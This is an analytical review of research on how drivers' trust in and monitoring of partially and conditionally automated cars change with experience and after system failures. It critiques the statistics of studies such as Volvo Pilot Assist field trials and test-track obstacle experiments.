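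Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group and also grew, from a lower start, in the over-critical group. In the group with the idealised description, trust began somewhat higher but fell from drive to drive without recovering, as drivers ran into problems that nobody had mentioned. The correctly informed drivers ran into the same problems, but their trust kept rising. A description therefore determines both a driver's first trust score and whether the driver sees a later event as expected behaviour or as contradicting what they were told.

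An advertisement that shows only what a car does well resembles the idealised description, so it probably raises trust slightly at first, until the car's limits appear. If they don't appear for years, nothing lowers that trust. Drivers might also meet the limits without connecting them to the car's quality. *Introduction matters* (Körber, Baseler and Bengler, 2018) used introductory information to raise or lower drivers' trust before an automated drive. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that takeover requests, even unexplained ones, do not reduce people's acceptance of a system.

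In the commuting study, drivers' prior trust in automation did not predict how they judged the system or the experience of using it. This surprised Strayer and colleagues, who had expected drivers who trusted automation beforehand to enjoy it more.

### What happens to trust in a break

In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues measured trust before and after a one-week break between sessions. Twenty-five people supervised a simulated Level 2 car that braked too abruptly at some junctions. Of the 17 whose trust rose in the first session, 12 trusted the car less after the break. Of the seven whose trust fell, six trusted it more. Changes in trust during the first session and during the break had a correlation of −0.57, which Hunter and colleagues interpret as people forgetting some of the trust or distrust they had gained.

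There is a more mundane explanation. Hunter and colleagues correlated the change in each person's trust rating during the session with the change over the following week. Both changes are calculated from the rating at the end of the session, so a person who happens to give a slightly high rating then will seem to have gained trust during the session and lost it over the week.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for an extreme case. Suppose nobody's trust ever changes, and each rating differs from it only by random noise of variance σ². Each difference then has a variance of 2σ², and the covariance between them is −σ², so the correlation is

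−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

Pure noise would produce a correlation of −0.5, which is within the 95% confidence interval around the reported figure (−0.79 to −0.23). Some real forgetting may also have happened, but the correlation can't show it.

Average ratings for a whole group avoid this problem because random errors largely cancel out. According to Hunter and colleagues' summary, Hartwich and colleagues (2019) measured trust after a simulator drive and again eight weeks later, just before the same people drove a real automated car, and found no significant difference. The system had worked perfectly, so the participants had no bad experience to forget. The move from a simulator to a real car may also have hidden a change in trust in either direction.

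In the study with the longest break, Qu and colleagues found that trust rose during the simulator sessions and had fallen four months later, but was still higher than before the experiment. A driver returning to a system after months away thus seems to keep some of the added trust while lacking recent practice.

### Does the trust exceed what the car can do?

Trust rose in almost all of these experiments, but that does not by itself show over-trust, although people often cite the experiments as evidence of it. A driver who starts out too sceptical should trust a good car more after driving it, and few of the researchers compared trust with what the system could do.

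For *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (2018), Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues surveyed 106 employees of the Dutch ministry responsible for roads, none of whom had ever been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes in cars from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo, on a motorway, a rural road and an urban road, and also rode as a passenger. Before and after, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without their taking over.

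| Situation on the motorway | Trust before | Trust after | Could the cars handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | Yes |
| A curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | Not always |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | Unreliably |
| A deer crossing | 2.69 | 2.20 | No |

Trust rose in two of the 12 situations, both of which all the cars could handle, and fell in five. An overall trust score would have obscured these opposite changes. One of the situations where trust fell was driving on curves, where the cars sometimes strayed out of their lane. Drivers had over-trusted the cars on curves before they ever sat in one. Most ran into the problem during 20 minutes of driving, which corrected much of that over-trust.

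Participants learned both from driving and from an expert in the front passenger seat, who explained how each car worked. A buyer who drives away from the dealer alone gets less help. The expert's explanations may be why trust also fell for rain, deer and night driving, which the participants had not encountered on the road.

The idealised description in the cruise control thesis also produced over-trust. Drivers given that description began with more trust in the same system than correctly informed drivers, and lost that extra trust as they used it. In both experiments, the excess trust came from what people believed beforehand, and driving reduced it.

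The clearest evidence that over-trust grows with good experience is what drivers forgot. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers on the road tended to forget system limits they had read about in the manual but never encountered. Their overall trust stayed high and steady while their knowledge of when not to trust the system shrank. Drivers in the simulator also forgot, correctly, the problems they had read about that did not exist. But drivers can't tell a false warning from a true one about a rare event until the event happens. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* reports that by the second drive, drivers in the simulator were already less wary of the problems that hadn't occurred.

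The commuting study offers weaker evidence. Trust rose from 3.25 to 3.75, but drivers' ratings of how often the system malfunctioned unexpectedly did not change, and neither did their view of how much safer it made driving. Gold and colleagues (2015) had found something similar, according to Walker and colleagues. After a 20-minute simulator drive with three takeovers, participants trusted the system more but saw less of a safety advantage in it. Trust questionnaires may partly measure familiarity, which grows with use whether or not the driver thinks any better of the car. Strayer and colleagues also had no independent measure of the cars' reliability, so they cannot rule out that their drivers started with too little trust and moved towards the right level.

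The Mercedes experiment is also ambiguous. Drive Pilot warns drivers of its limits, so the trust score of 6.12 out of seven may have been justified. But after using it, some participants let go of the steering wheel when only the car's Level 2 system was on, and the car had to warn them to take hold again. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers overestimated the Level 2 system or had lost track of which system was on. If they overestimated it, they had extended their justified trust in Drive Pilot to a system that did not warrant it.

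## How drivers' monitoring changes with use

Rising trust does little harm if drivers keep watching the road. In some field trials of Level 2 cars, drivers used their phones and ate more often after a few weeks than at the start. Other trials found no such change, or found the same change in manual driving. It is also hard to tell why a driver has stopped watching, because trust is only one possible reason.

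### Three causes of weaker monitoring

Bainbridge warned that people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for long. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. It grows during a single drive and eases after a rest. It should affect a driver who distrusts the car as much as one who trusts it.

Drivers may also turn to another task, such as reading a message or eating, because the system seems to manage without them. They can do this without being tired, even five minutes into the morning commute. It should become more common over days and weeks, as the car goes longer without a mistake.

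A driver's mind can wander while their eyes stay on the road. Cameras don't detect this, so researchers have to ask drivers about it or infer it from their responses to test signals.

The causes can combine, as when a bored driver picks up a phone to stay awake. But a rest break would help only a tired driver, and an alarm that tracks gaze would help only one who looks away.

### A reliable system and a second task

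In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation that involved several tasks at once. Automation handled one of the tasks, watching for system faults, and participants were supposed to notice when it failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

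After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

The results fit a shift of attention better than fatigue alone. People with other work to do focused on it once the automation had settled into a steady pattern. If 20 minutes of watching had worn people out, it should also have affected those who only had to watch and those whose automation varied. But half-hour sessions can't rule out fatigue on a three-hour motorway drive.

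Drivers probably won't become less complacent with experience either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Level 2 drivers are supposed to do nothing but watch the road and the system, like the participants who only had to monitor, but they can add a second task whenever they like.

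### Four weeks in a Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds continuous steering. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) re-analysed those ten drivers as group A and added ten drivers as group B and nine as group C. Because the two papers share ten drivers, the second is not a fully independent replication of the first.

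All 29 drivers lived around Boston. Each had about 90 minutes of training, then used the car as they would their own. Analysts watched the cabin video and coded, second by second, whether the driver was doing something that needed their hands as well as their eyes. This covered using phones or the car's own controls, eating, grooming, reaching for things and reading. The analysis included only driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads, and compared the first two weeks with the last two.

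| Share of time on such tasks | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first, spending less time on other tasks with Pilot Assist than when they drove by hand, but by the second fortnight they were spending more. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks throughout the month.

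Reagan and colleagues tested these differences with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a driver goes from spending 10% of the time on side tasks to 25%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/3, which is an odds ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so a 95% confidence interval that includes 1 is compatible with no change.

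| Odds ratio for side tasks (95% interval) | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

Only group B showed a statistically significant rise over the month, though group A's rise was just short of significance. In the first fortnight, group C was significantly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second fortnight the difference was no longer significant, partly because the group had also begun to do more secondary tasks when driving manually.

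The intervals are wide because the groups hardly used the system. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B together recorded 0.6 hours of usable Pilot Assist driving. A quarter of that time, about nine minutes, was spent almost entirely on activities like eating and grooming, so one driver eating a long meal could account for much of the rise. Group C's figures are based on far more driving, 18 hours in the first two weeks and nearly eight in the next two.

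Some of the apparent change may also come from differences in who was using the system over time. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried Pilot Assist carefully and decided not to keep using it. If careful drivers drop out, the remaining users are less careful on average, even if no individual driver's behaviour changes.

### Hands off the wheel

Volvo designed Pilot Assist for drivers who keep at least one hand on the wheel. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, an odds ratio of 9.55 (2.73–33.4). In the last two weeks, the odds of driving with both hands off were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (3.44–87.9). But group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in those weeks, so the 6.2% is about four minutes of hands-free driving.

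The other groups did not show this change. Group B's drivers almost never let go. Group C's drivers let go 1.5% of the time in the first fortnight and 2.0% in the second. Both figures were far higher than in manual driving, but the increase over the month was not significant.

Older figures from this research still circulate. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally described 20 drivers, ten in the Volvo and ten in a Range Rover that had only adaptive cruise control. It reported that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo footage and had all of it recoded. The researchers also dropped the Range Rover drivers, whose data had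 not gone through the same checks.

The correction describes ten drivers who were more than three times as likely to disengage after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. In the 2024 analysis, however, the hands-off ratio of 17 compares driving with Pilot Assist to manual driving, and the ratio comparing the end of the month to the start is closer to ten.

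### Why the third group differed

Group C's drivers spent more than twice as many hours on these roads as either of the other groups and switched the automation on more readily. Their cars had also received both software updates, the first of which made the steering support drop out less often. Their training stressed the benefits of the system, whereas the other groups' training stressed its limits. Any of these differences might explain why group C was so distracted so early, and the trial can't separate their effects.

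The trial also does not show that group C was distracted from the first drive onward. The typical driver in the group made 18 trips in the first fortnight, and trust can level off within about five drives, as Beggiato and colleagues found with cruise control. If these drivers relaxed over their first few trips, a two-week average would not show it.

The measure is also limited because a driver who holds a phone may still be watching the road, and one whose hands are free may be staring out of the side window. The cars date from 2017 and checked attention with a steering-wheel sensor. Reagan and colleagues regard the data as a benchmark from a less refined version of the technology.

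### Trials that found a smaller change, or none

Strayer and colleagues also tested the attention of the commuters in the AAA Foundation study, whose trust rose slightly over six to eight weeks. They tested them on the road at the beginning and end of that period, using a detection response task. A small device vibrates against the driver's skin every few seconds, and the driver presses a button as fast as possible. Drivers respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention.

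| Average response time | First session | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Easier motorway, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Easier motorway, Level 2 | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Harder motorway, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Harder motorway, Level 2 | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, so supervising the car seemed to demand more than driving it. With practice, this delay shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the easier road but barely changed on the harder one. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers at first paid more attention to the road under automation, and that some of this extra attention faded on the easier road.

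That is only one possible reading, because the button presses measure how much attention is left over but not what is using the rest. A new user may respond slowly because they are watching traffic or working out what the dashboard symbols mean. The later improvement could therefore reflect growing skill as well as a loss of vigilance. The effects are also small. Across both roads and sessions, the difference between Level 2 and manual driving had an effect size of 0.17, and was statistically significant partly because drivers responded to tens of thousands of vibrations.

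Strayer and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in drivers' brains and found no difference between automated and manual driving, or between the two sessions. One measure, parietal alpha power, rises when people disengage from what they see. It rose clearly when drivers closed their eyes but could not reliably distinguish driving from sitting in a parked car, so it could easily have missed mind-wandering.

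Between the two sessions, cameras filmed the participants on their commutes. They did more side tasks as the weeks went by, but the increase was similar whether the automation was on or off. Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers were becoming comfortable with multitasking in that particular car, regardless of what it could do. In the Volvo trial, groups A and C also did significantly more side tasks in manual driving in the second fortnight. Without manual driving for comparison, researchers would attribute the whole increase to the automation. However, people who use automation for more than 70% of their driving, as these commuters did, might also carry habits from it into manual driving.

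Other findings from the commutes do point to looser supervision. The cars issued more warnings over time, and drivers in the IIHS Tesla trial similarly set off more first-stage attention reminders. In surveys, drivers reported becoming more comfortable letting their minds wander and driving without watching the system closely. They also said they avoided the automation where risks were higher. The automation had no measurable effect on fatigue or fidgeting, which suggests that tiredness was not the main problem on trips of this length.

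A Dutch trial by Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, had a better baseline because people drove by hand for a month before they could use Level 2 automation for two months in the same cars. Usable data came from ten drivers of Teslas and BMWs. The range of their head movements did not change with experience or differ between automated driving and the baseline month.

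But head movement is a poor substitute for gaze, because a driver can glance down at a phone without moving their head much. The researchers had hoped to use head movement to work out where drivers were looking, but their software classified only 69% of cases correctly, which they judged too unreliable to use.

The strongest evidence against a general decline in monitoring comes from a larger trial that Stapel and colleagues summarise. Russell and colleagues (2018) followed 120 people for four weeks in cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Drivers did something besides driving 60% of the time, whether or not the automation was on. Automation also didn't change the share of time they looked away from the road or how long each glance away lasted. In the first week, though, some drivers ignored requests to hold the wheel because they wanted to find out what the car would do.

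These results deserve more weight than group A's four minutes of hands-free driving, because they come from four times as many people as the Volvo trial and include a direct measure of where those people looked. But they are averages, which can hide a minority who stop watching. Group C's results suggest that heavy users of the system may be that minority, but nine people are too few to establish it.

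### When drivers may look away

Drivers' attention shifts more clearly in Level 3 cars, where they are allowed to do other things. For the EU-funded L3Pilot project, Metz, Wörle and colleagues invited 31 people to a simulator on six different days (*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, 2020). The simulated car drove itself on the motorway and gave 15 seconds' notice when the driver had to take over. Participants could bring whatever they wanted to read, eat or watch.

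In the first session the drivers spent 68% of the automated time on side tasks, and in later sessions about 80%. Time on tasks that occupied their hands grew faster, from 32% in the first session to 59% in the fourth and 63% in the sixth. The share of time they looked at the road fell from 30% to 20% by the fourth session, when they had driven for about three hours, and then stayed there.

This shows how quickly people can shift their attention when they are allowed to, but it isn't complacency, because a Level 3 driver has no duty to monitor. The commuters in Large and colleagues' study shifted theirs even faster, since most were using their phones on the first day.

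As the participants watched the road less overall, they continued to watch it more while the car was overtaking than while it stayed in its lane. The difference was about five percentage points in the share of time they spent watching.

In a larger version of the experiment, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) compared Level 3 with Level 4, at which the car does not depend on the driver to take over. The 61 drivers' attention changed with experience in much the same way at both levels. Having to be available for a takeover request apparently did not limit this change in the Level 3 drivers. The experiment did not test whether having to watch throughout the drive, as in a Level 2 car, would limit it.

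### Whether trust explains the change

Drivers' trust and their engagement in side tasks both rose over the first four sessions of the 2020 simulator study. Metz and colleagues think it likely that greater trust led drivers to do more side tasks, but they acknowledge that the causal relation is unclear. Both could have risen with experience without either affecting the other.

*How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022) compared drivers with one another rather than across sessions. The researchers gave 40 drivers a questionnaire before a simulated automated drive and divided them into a trustful and a distrustful group. The trustful drivers did more side tasks and spent less time monitoring the road. Because the questionnaire came first, the drivers' behaviour during the drive can't have affected their answers.

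But the researchers sorted people by the trust they already had, and trusting people may differ in other ways. Someone who is relaxed about risk might both rate the car highly and pick up a phone, without one causing the other. Körber, Baseler and Bengler used introductory information to raise or lower trust deliberately, which is a better test of cause and effect.

Petkac, Sato and colleagues, in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), found that the trust drivers report can differ from the trust their behaviour suggests. Twenty-five people drove the same simulated car through eight near misses. The researchers told one group that the car was Level 2 and that they should keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. They told the other group that the car would handle everything but might ask them to take over, as at Level 3.

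The two groups reported similar trust on two questionnaires but held their hands in different positions. On a five-point scale from resting in the lap (1) to the top of the wheel (5), the Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45. Petkac and colleagues treat a higher hand position as a sign of lower trust, and conclude that observing behaviour provides information that the questionnaires do not.

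A simpler explanation is that the Level 2 group held the wheel because they were told to, which is weak evidence of how much they trusted the car. The only significant correlation between the hand scale and a questionnaire was also in the wrong direction, since Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher. With only 25 people, the study could also have missed a real difference in reported trust. The study is better evidence that hand position is a doubtful measure of trust than that trust has no effect on monitoring.

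Among the AAA Foundation's commuters, trust in automation did not predict how much attention drivers reported paying. In the 2020 simulator study, reported trust fell slightly after the fourth session, but drivers spent no less time on side tasks. By then, picking up the phone may have become a habit that no longer depended on how much they trusted the car. If so, a driver who loses some trust in the system will not necessarily go back to watching the road.

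## What happens when the system fails, and what failure does to trust

Weaker monitoring does a driver no harm until the car fails. Two simulator studies from Munich, published in *Human Factors* in 2026, examined what happens then. Participants made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, and the last drive ended in a failure without warning.

Of the 22 drivers who had never seen the system reach a limit, 19 (86%) intervened only after the car had missed a speed sign, and two crashed. Of the 23 who had experienced five announced limits on each drive, 15 (65%) intervened that late, and one crashed.

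Drivers might learn from announced limits that the system is imperfect and needs watching, or that a warning always comes when they have to act, so they don't need to watch. If they had mainly learned to wait for a warning, the group with announced limits should have intervened later than the other group, but it didn't.

The evidence that the limits helped is weak, though. With groups this small, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the limits made no difference (by Fisher's exact test). The groups also came from separate studies, so the drivers were not randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways. Still, most drivers in both groups were late. Both groups had made the same number of drives, so comparing them can't show whether experience with the system made drivers later.

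Drivers consistently spent about 20% of the time looking away, but their individual glances away became longer. Some of the drivers who reacted late were probably looking elsewhere, but drivers also fail to act on things they are looking at.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each participant spent half an hour supervising a car that steered itself behind a robot-driven lead car at about 70 km/h. Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could glimpse the obstacle from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it and see it in full about three seconds before.

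In the first experiment, the car braked by itself. In the other two it did not, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

The drivers had enough time to stop. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in three seconds, and hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 24 metres. That leaves a driver more than a second and a half to react.

The drivers also knew they were responsible. All of them had instructions to supervise the car throughout. In the second experiment, written instructions stressed that they must intervene when necessary, and the car displayed a warning if they looked away too much. In the third, they attended a class on the car's limits about a week beforehand, and some had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither reminders nor instructions prevented the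 crashes.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. They call this an expectation mismatch, which closely resembles automation bias.

The second experiment included an earlier failure, in which the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes. Some drivers did not steer back, and their cars returned by themselves after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues wanted to know whether drivers respond badly only to the first failure, as earlier research on automation had suggested. But this drift may have been a poor lesson, because a driver who did nothing and came to no harm could reasonably conclude that the car corrects its own mistakes.

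The 28% crash rate is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. Any contact counted as a crash, and some people would knowingly drive over a rubbish bag. A safety driver was in the car, and the researchers had told participants that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving", which may have led them to think the car didn't need supervision. But the experiments show that a driver can watch the road, hold the wheel, understand the instructions and still not intervene.

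*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared drivers supervising the automation with people driving by hand in a simulator. When a hazard developed, the supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and their time to collision was shorter. Most manual drivers acted before they had to. But there was little reliable difference in how soon the two groups first looked at the hazards.

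One comparison of first looks was statistically significant, for a pedestrian on the left who approached the road but never became a hazard. The researchers suspect a false positive, because drivers usually looked before the pedestrian reached the kerb, when the scene was identical to one in which the pedestrian did become a hazard.

These results limit what eye trackers can show about supervision. Long glances away are good evidence of poor monitoring, since a driver looking at a phone will miss an obstacle, but eyes on the road are much weaker evidence that a driver is monitoring well. In the four-week trial, 120 drivers looked away no more with automation than without it. That rules out only one kind of decline, and it doesn't show whether those drivers would have braked for a stationary car. To find that out, researchers have to stage a failure and observe which drivers respond.

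### How trust falls and recovers

In the simulator, drivers who lose trust in the car after a failure can regain it within minutes.

In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues had 31 people play Tetris while a Level 3 car overtook other vehicles on a simulated motorway. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtakes and each takeover request. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned just before the fourth rating. It gave a visual and audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

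A second experiment, with 47 people, repeated the malfunction without the takeover requests. Some participants knew in advance that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and had practised the emergency stop. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
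| Malfunction, first experiment (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, no explanation beforehand (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, explained beforehand (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Second takeover request (31) | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |

Trust fell after the malfunction, but a single overtaking manoeuvre brought it back to roughly its earlier level. The questionnaire was slightly longer just after the malfunction, but this can't explain most of the fall. In the first experiment, people whose car had not malfunctioned answered the same longer version at that point, and their average rating fell by only 0.11.

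Guo and Yang's running tally can't easily reproduce so quick a recovery. In that model, one success makes up for one failure only if

success weight / failure weight ≥ α / β

where α and β are the accumulated weights of good and bad experience before the failure. A rating of 5.69 out of seven corresponds to a trust of about 0.78 on the model's scale, which makes α/β about 3.6. The success would therefore have to count for more than three times as much as the failure, whereas most of Guo and Yang's participants gave failures more weight.

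A likely reason is that the malfunction was mild. The car detected its own fault, alerted the driver and parked. Someone could see that as a failure of the sensors but a success for the safety mechanism. An unannounced failure, in which the driver has to prevent the crash, offers no such reassurance.

Trust did not recover after the second takeover request, but it was rated only once more, again with the longer questionnaire. The benefit of explaining the malfunction is also uncertain. Kraus and colleagues found a significant dip in trust among people who were not given the explanation and no significant dip among those who were. With only 11 and 12 people in the groups, this is weak evidence that the dips differed.

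Trust recovered only partly in a longer experiment. In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, Mishler (2019) had 122 undergraduates complete seven simulated drives and rate their trust after each. On the fourth drive, the automation encountered a critical hazard. It avoided the hazard for some students, issued a takeover request for others and failed to detect it for the rest.

Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, it was unaffected among students whose car had avoided the hazard but fell significantly in the other two groups. In those two groups, it then rose over the last three drives but didn't return to its earlier level. The severity of the failure might explain why trust recovered less fully than in Kraus and colleagues' experiments, but it can't explain the result for the students who received a takeover request, since their car had detected that the driver needed to take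 over.

A takeover request shows that the car can't handle a particular situation but can detect it. The driver should therefore trust the car's driving less in that situation and trust its warnings more. A single overall trust score can't separate these two changes, so a lower score after a takeover request may not show whether the driver's trust has become better or worse calibrated.

Mishler also tested whether errors reduce trust more when the task looks easy, by having some students drive in daylight and others at night. Trust did not differ consistently between the two groups. But the students didn't find night driving any harder, so the result is weak evidence either way.

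### Early and late failures

In Proctor's pod trials, passengers recovered faster from a late failure than from an early one, but their trust ended at the same level in both cases. Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, tested the same question within a single 35-minute drive. They put 61 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway and let them do as they liked.

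For about half of the drivers, the lane markings disappeared one minute into the drive. The car zigzagged for 350 metres, straying up to 1.2 metres sideways, until the markings returned. The other drivers met the same problem near the end. Between those two points, everyone saw the car correctly handle roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer.

Drivers who experienced the failure early trusted the car more at the next rating, six minutes later, but their trust rose no further as the car handled more situations. The other drivers' trust kept rising until they experienced the failure later. Relative to ordinary driving, the late failure immediately lowered trust by about 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 for the early failure.

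Manchon and colleagues conclude that an early failure has a lasting effect on trust, but most of their analysis compares people who had seen a failure with people who had not yet seen one. The questionnaire at the end of the drive is a fairer test, because by then everyone had experienced the failure and a final takeover request. The difference between the early-failure and late-failure groups was largest among the 28 drivers who had been less trusting beforehand. Average trust rose from 44 to 59 among those who had the early failure and from 42 to 70 among those who had the late one, even though the late failure was much more recent. These groups are small, and the drive was too short to show whether the difference would last.

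The practical concern is a failure that comes late, because an owner whose car has worked for months may dismiss its first mistake as a one-off glitch. The car in this experiment zigzagged because it had lost the lane markings, and it would presumably do so again wherever they were missing. In interviews afterwards, most drivers hadn't understood why it zigzagged, and were surprised to learn that it needed markings at all. They could come to trust the car less and still not know where it was likely to fail.

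False information from the car damaged trust less than bad driving did. For some participants, coloured lights around the cabin signalled a hazard four times when there was none, and twice failed to signal a real one that the car then handled well. Drivers said they understood the car less when this happened, but their trust did not measurably change. Some explained a false alarm by assuming they had missed a real hazard.

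### When ratings change faster than choices

Drivers' decisions may not follow the car's performance, even if their stated trust does. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a simulated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down lorry or a pedestrian crossing. Half of the students began each session with ten videos in which the car always succeeded, and the other half with ten in which it always failed. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each student completed a session at every accuracy level.

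Students adjusted their ratings quickly. Among those who had begun with ten successes, average trust fell from 5.45 to 4.33 out of seven at the start of the 70% phase and from 5.29 to 4.45 at the start of the 80% phase. At 95% it did not change significantly. These students needed about two videos to adjust, compared with about four for those who had begun with ten failures. Over all 20 videos, ratings differed clearly between the three accuracy levels, but whether a student had begun with successes or failures no longer made much difference.

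The students' choices showed the reverse pattern. Each video paused before the outcome, and the student said whether they would take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. Students who had begun with successes more often made choices that matched the car's performance, and they changed fewer of them afterwards. Accuracy had no significant effect on either measure.

Neither measure shows clearly that people knew the car was unreliable and relied on it anyway. The trust questions were about "this situation", and ratings fell sharply after a video with a failure and rose again after the next success. Average trust was therefore bound to be lower in a session with six failures than in a session with one, even if the students had formed no view of the car's general reliability.

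The measure of choices is even harder to interpret. A choice counted as a match if the student left the car alone and the car succeeded, or took over when the car would have failed. A student who could spot every failure in advance would score 100% however accurate the car was. All the failures happened in bad weather, so fog or snow gave students a clue. The score mixes reliance with skill at predicting failures. Students were also watching a video, so neither choice put them in danger.

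*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with real footage. Seventy people watched an automated car drive well in one recording and make errors in another, such as failing to get through a construction zone. Beforehand, some had watched a video about the dangers of automated cars, some a video about their safety benefits, and some neither. The car's errors lowered trust, while the introductory videos had no significant effect. But everyone saw both kinds of driving and at most one introductory video, so the experiment was much better able to detect an effect of the errors.

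In both video experiments, failures were also far more common than on the road, so viewers could learn from them within an hour.

### Whether partial automation changes crash rates

Investigations of individual crashes, including those involving BlueCruise, link over-reliance to deaths but don't measure how many crashes the same systems prevented. Researchers estimate the net effect by comparing crash or insurance records for cars with and without the technology.

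The most direct comparison comes from IIHS (2024), which describes two analyses of the same Nissan and BMW models. One used insurance claims from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), whose data cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. The other, by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022.

In the claims data, Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further benefit. BMWs and Minis with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction.

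Cicchino's figures looked more favourable to partial automation at first.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate compared with unequipped Rogues |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

The last step, from 54% to 62%, means Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer of these crashes than Rogues with adaptive cruise control. Their lane-departure crash rate was also 44% lower than that of unequipped cars. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Since the system is mostly off on those roads, the benefit probably has another cause.

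Cicchino identified headlights as one possible explanation for the differences in crash rates. The differences were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. People who pay for the extra equipment may also drive differently. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on any type of road. Cicchino couldn't isolate its effect on front-to-rear crashes, because BMWs with partial automation also had a more advanced crash-prevention system.

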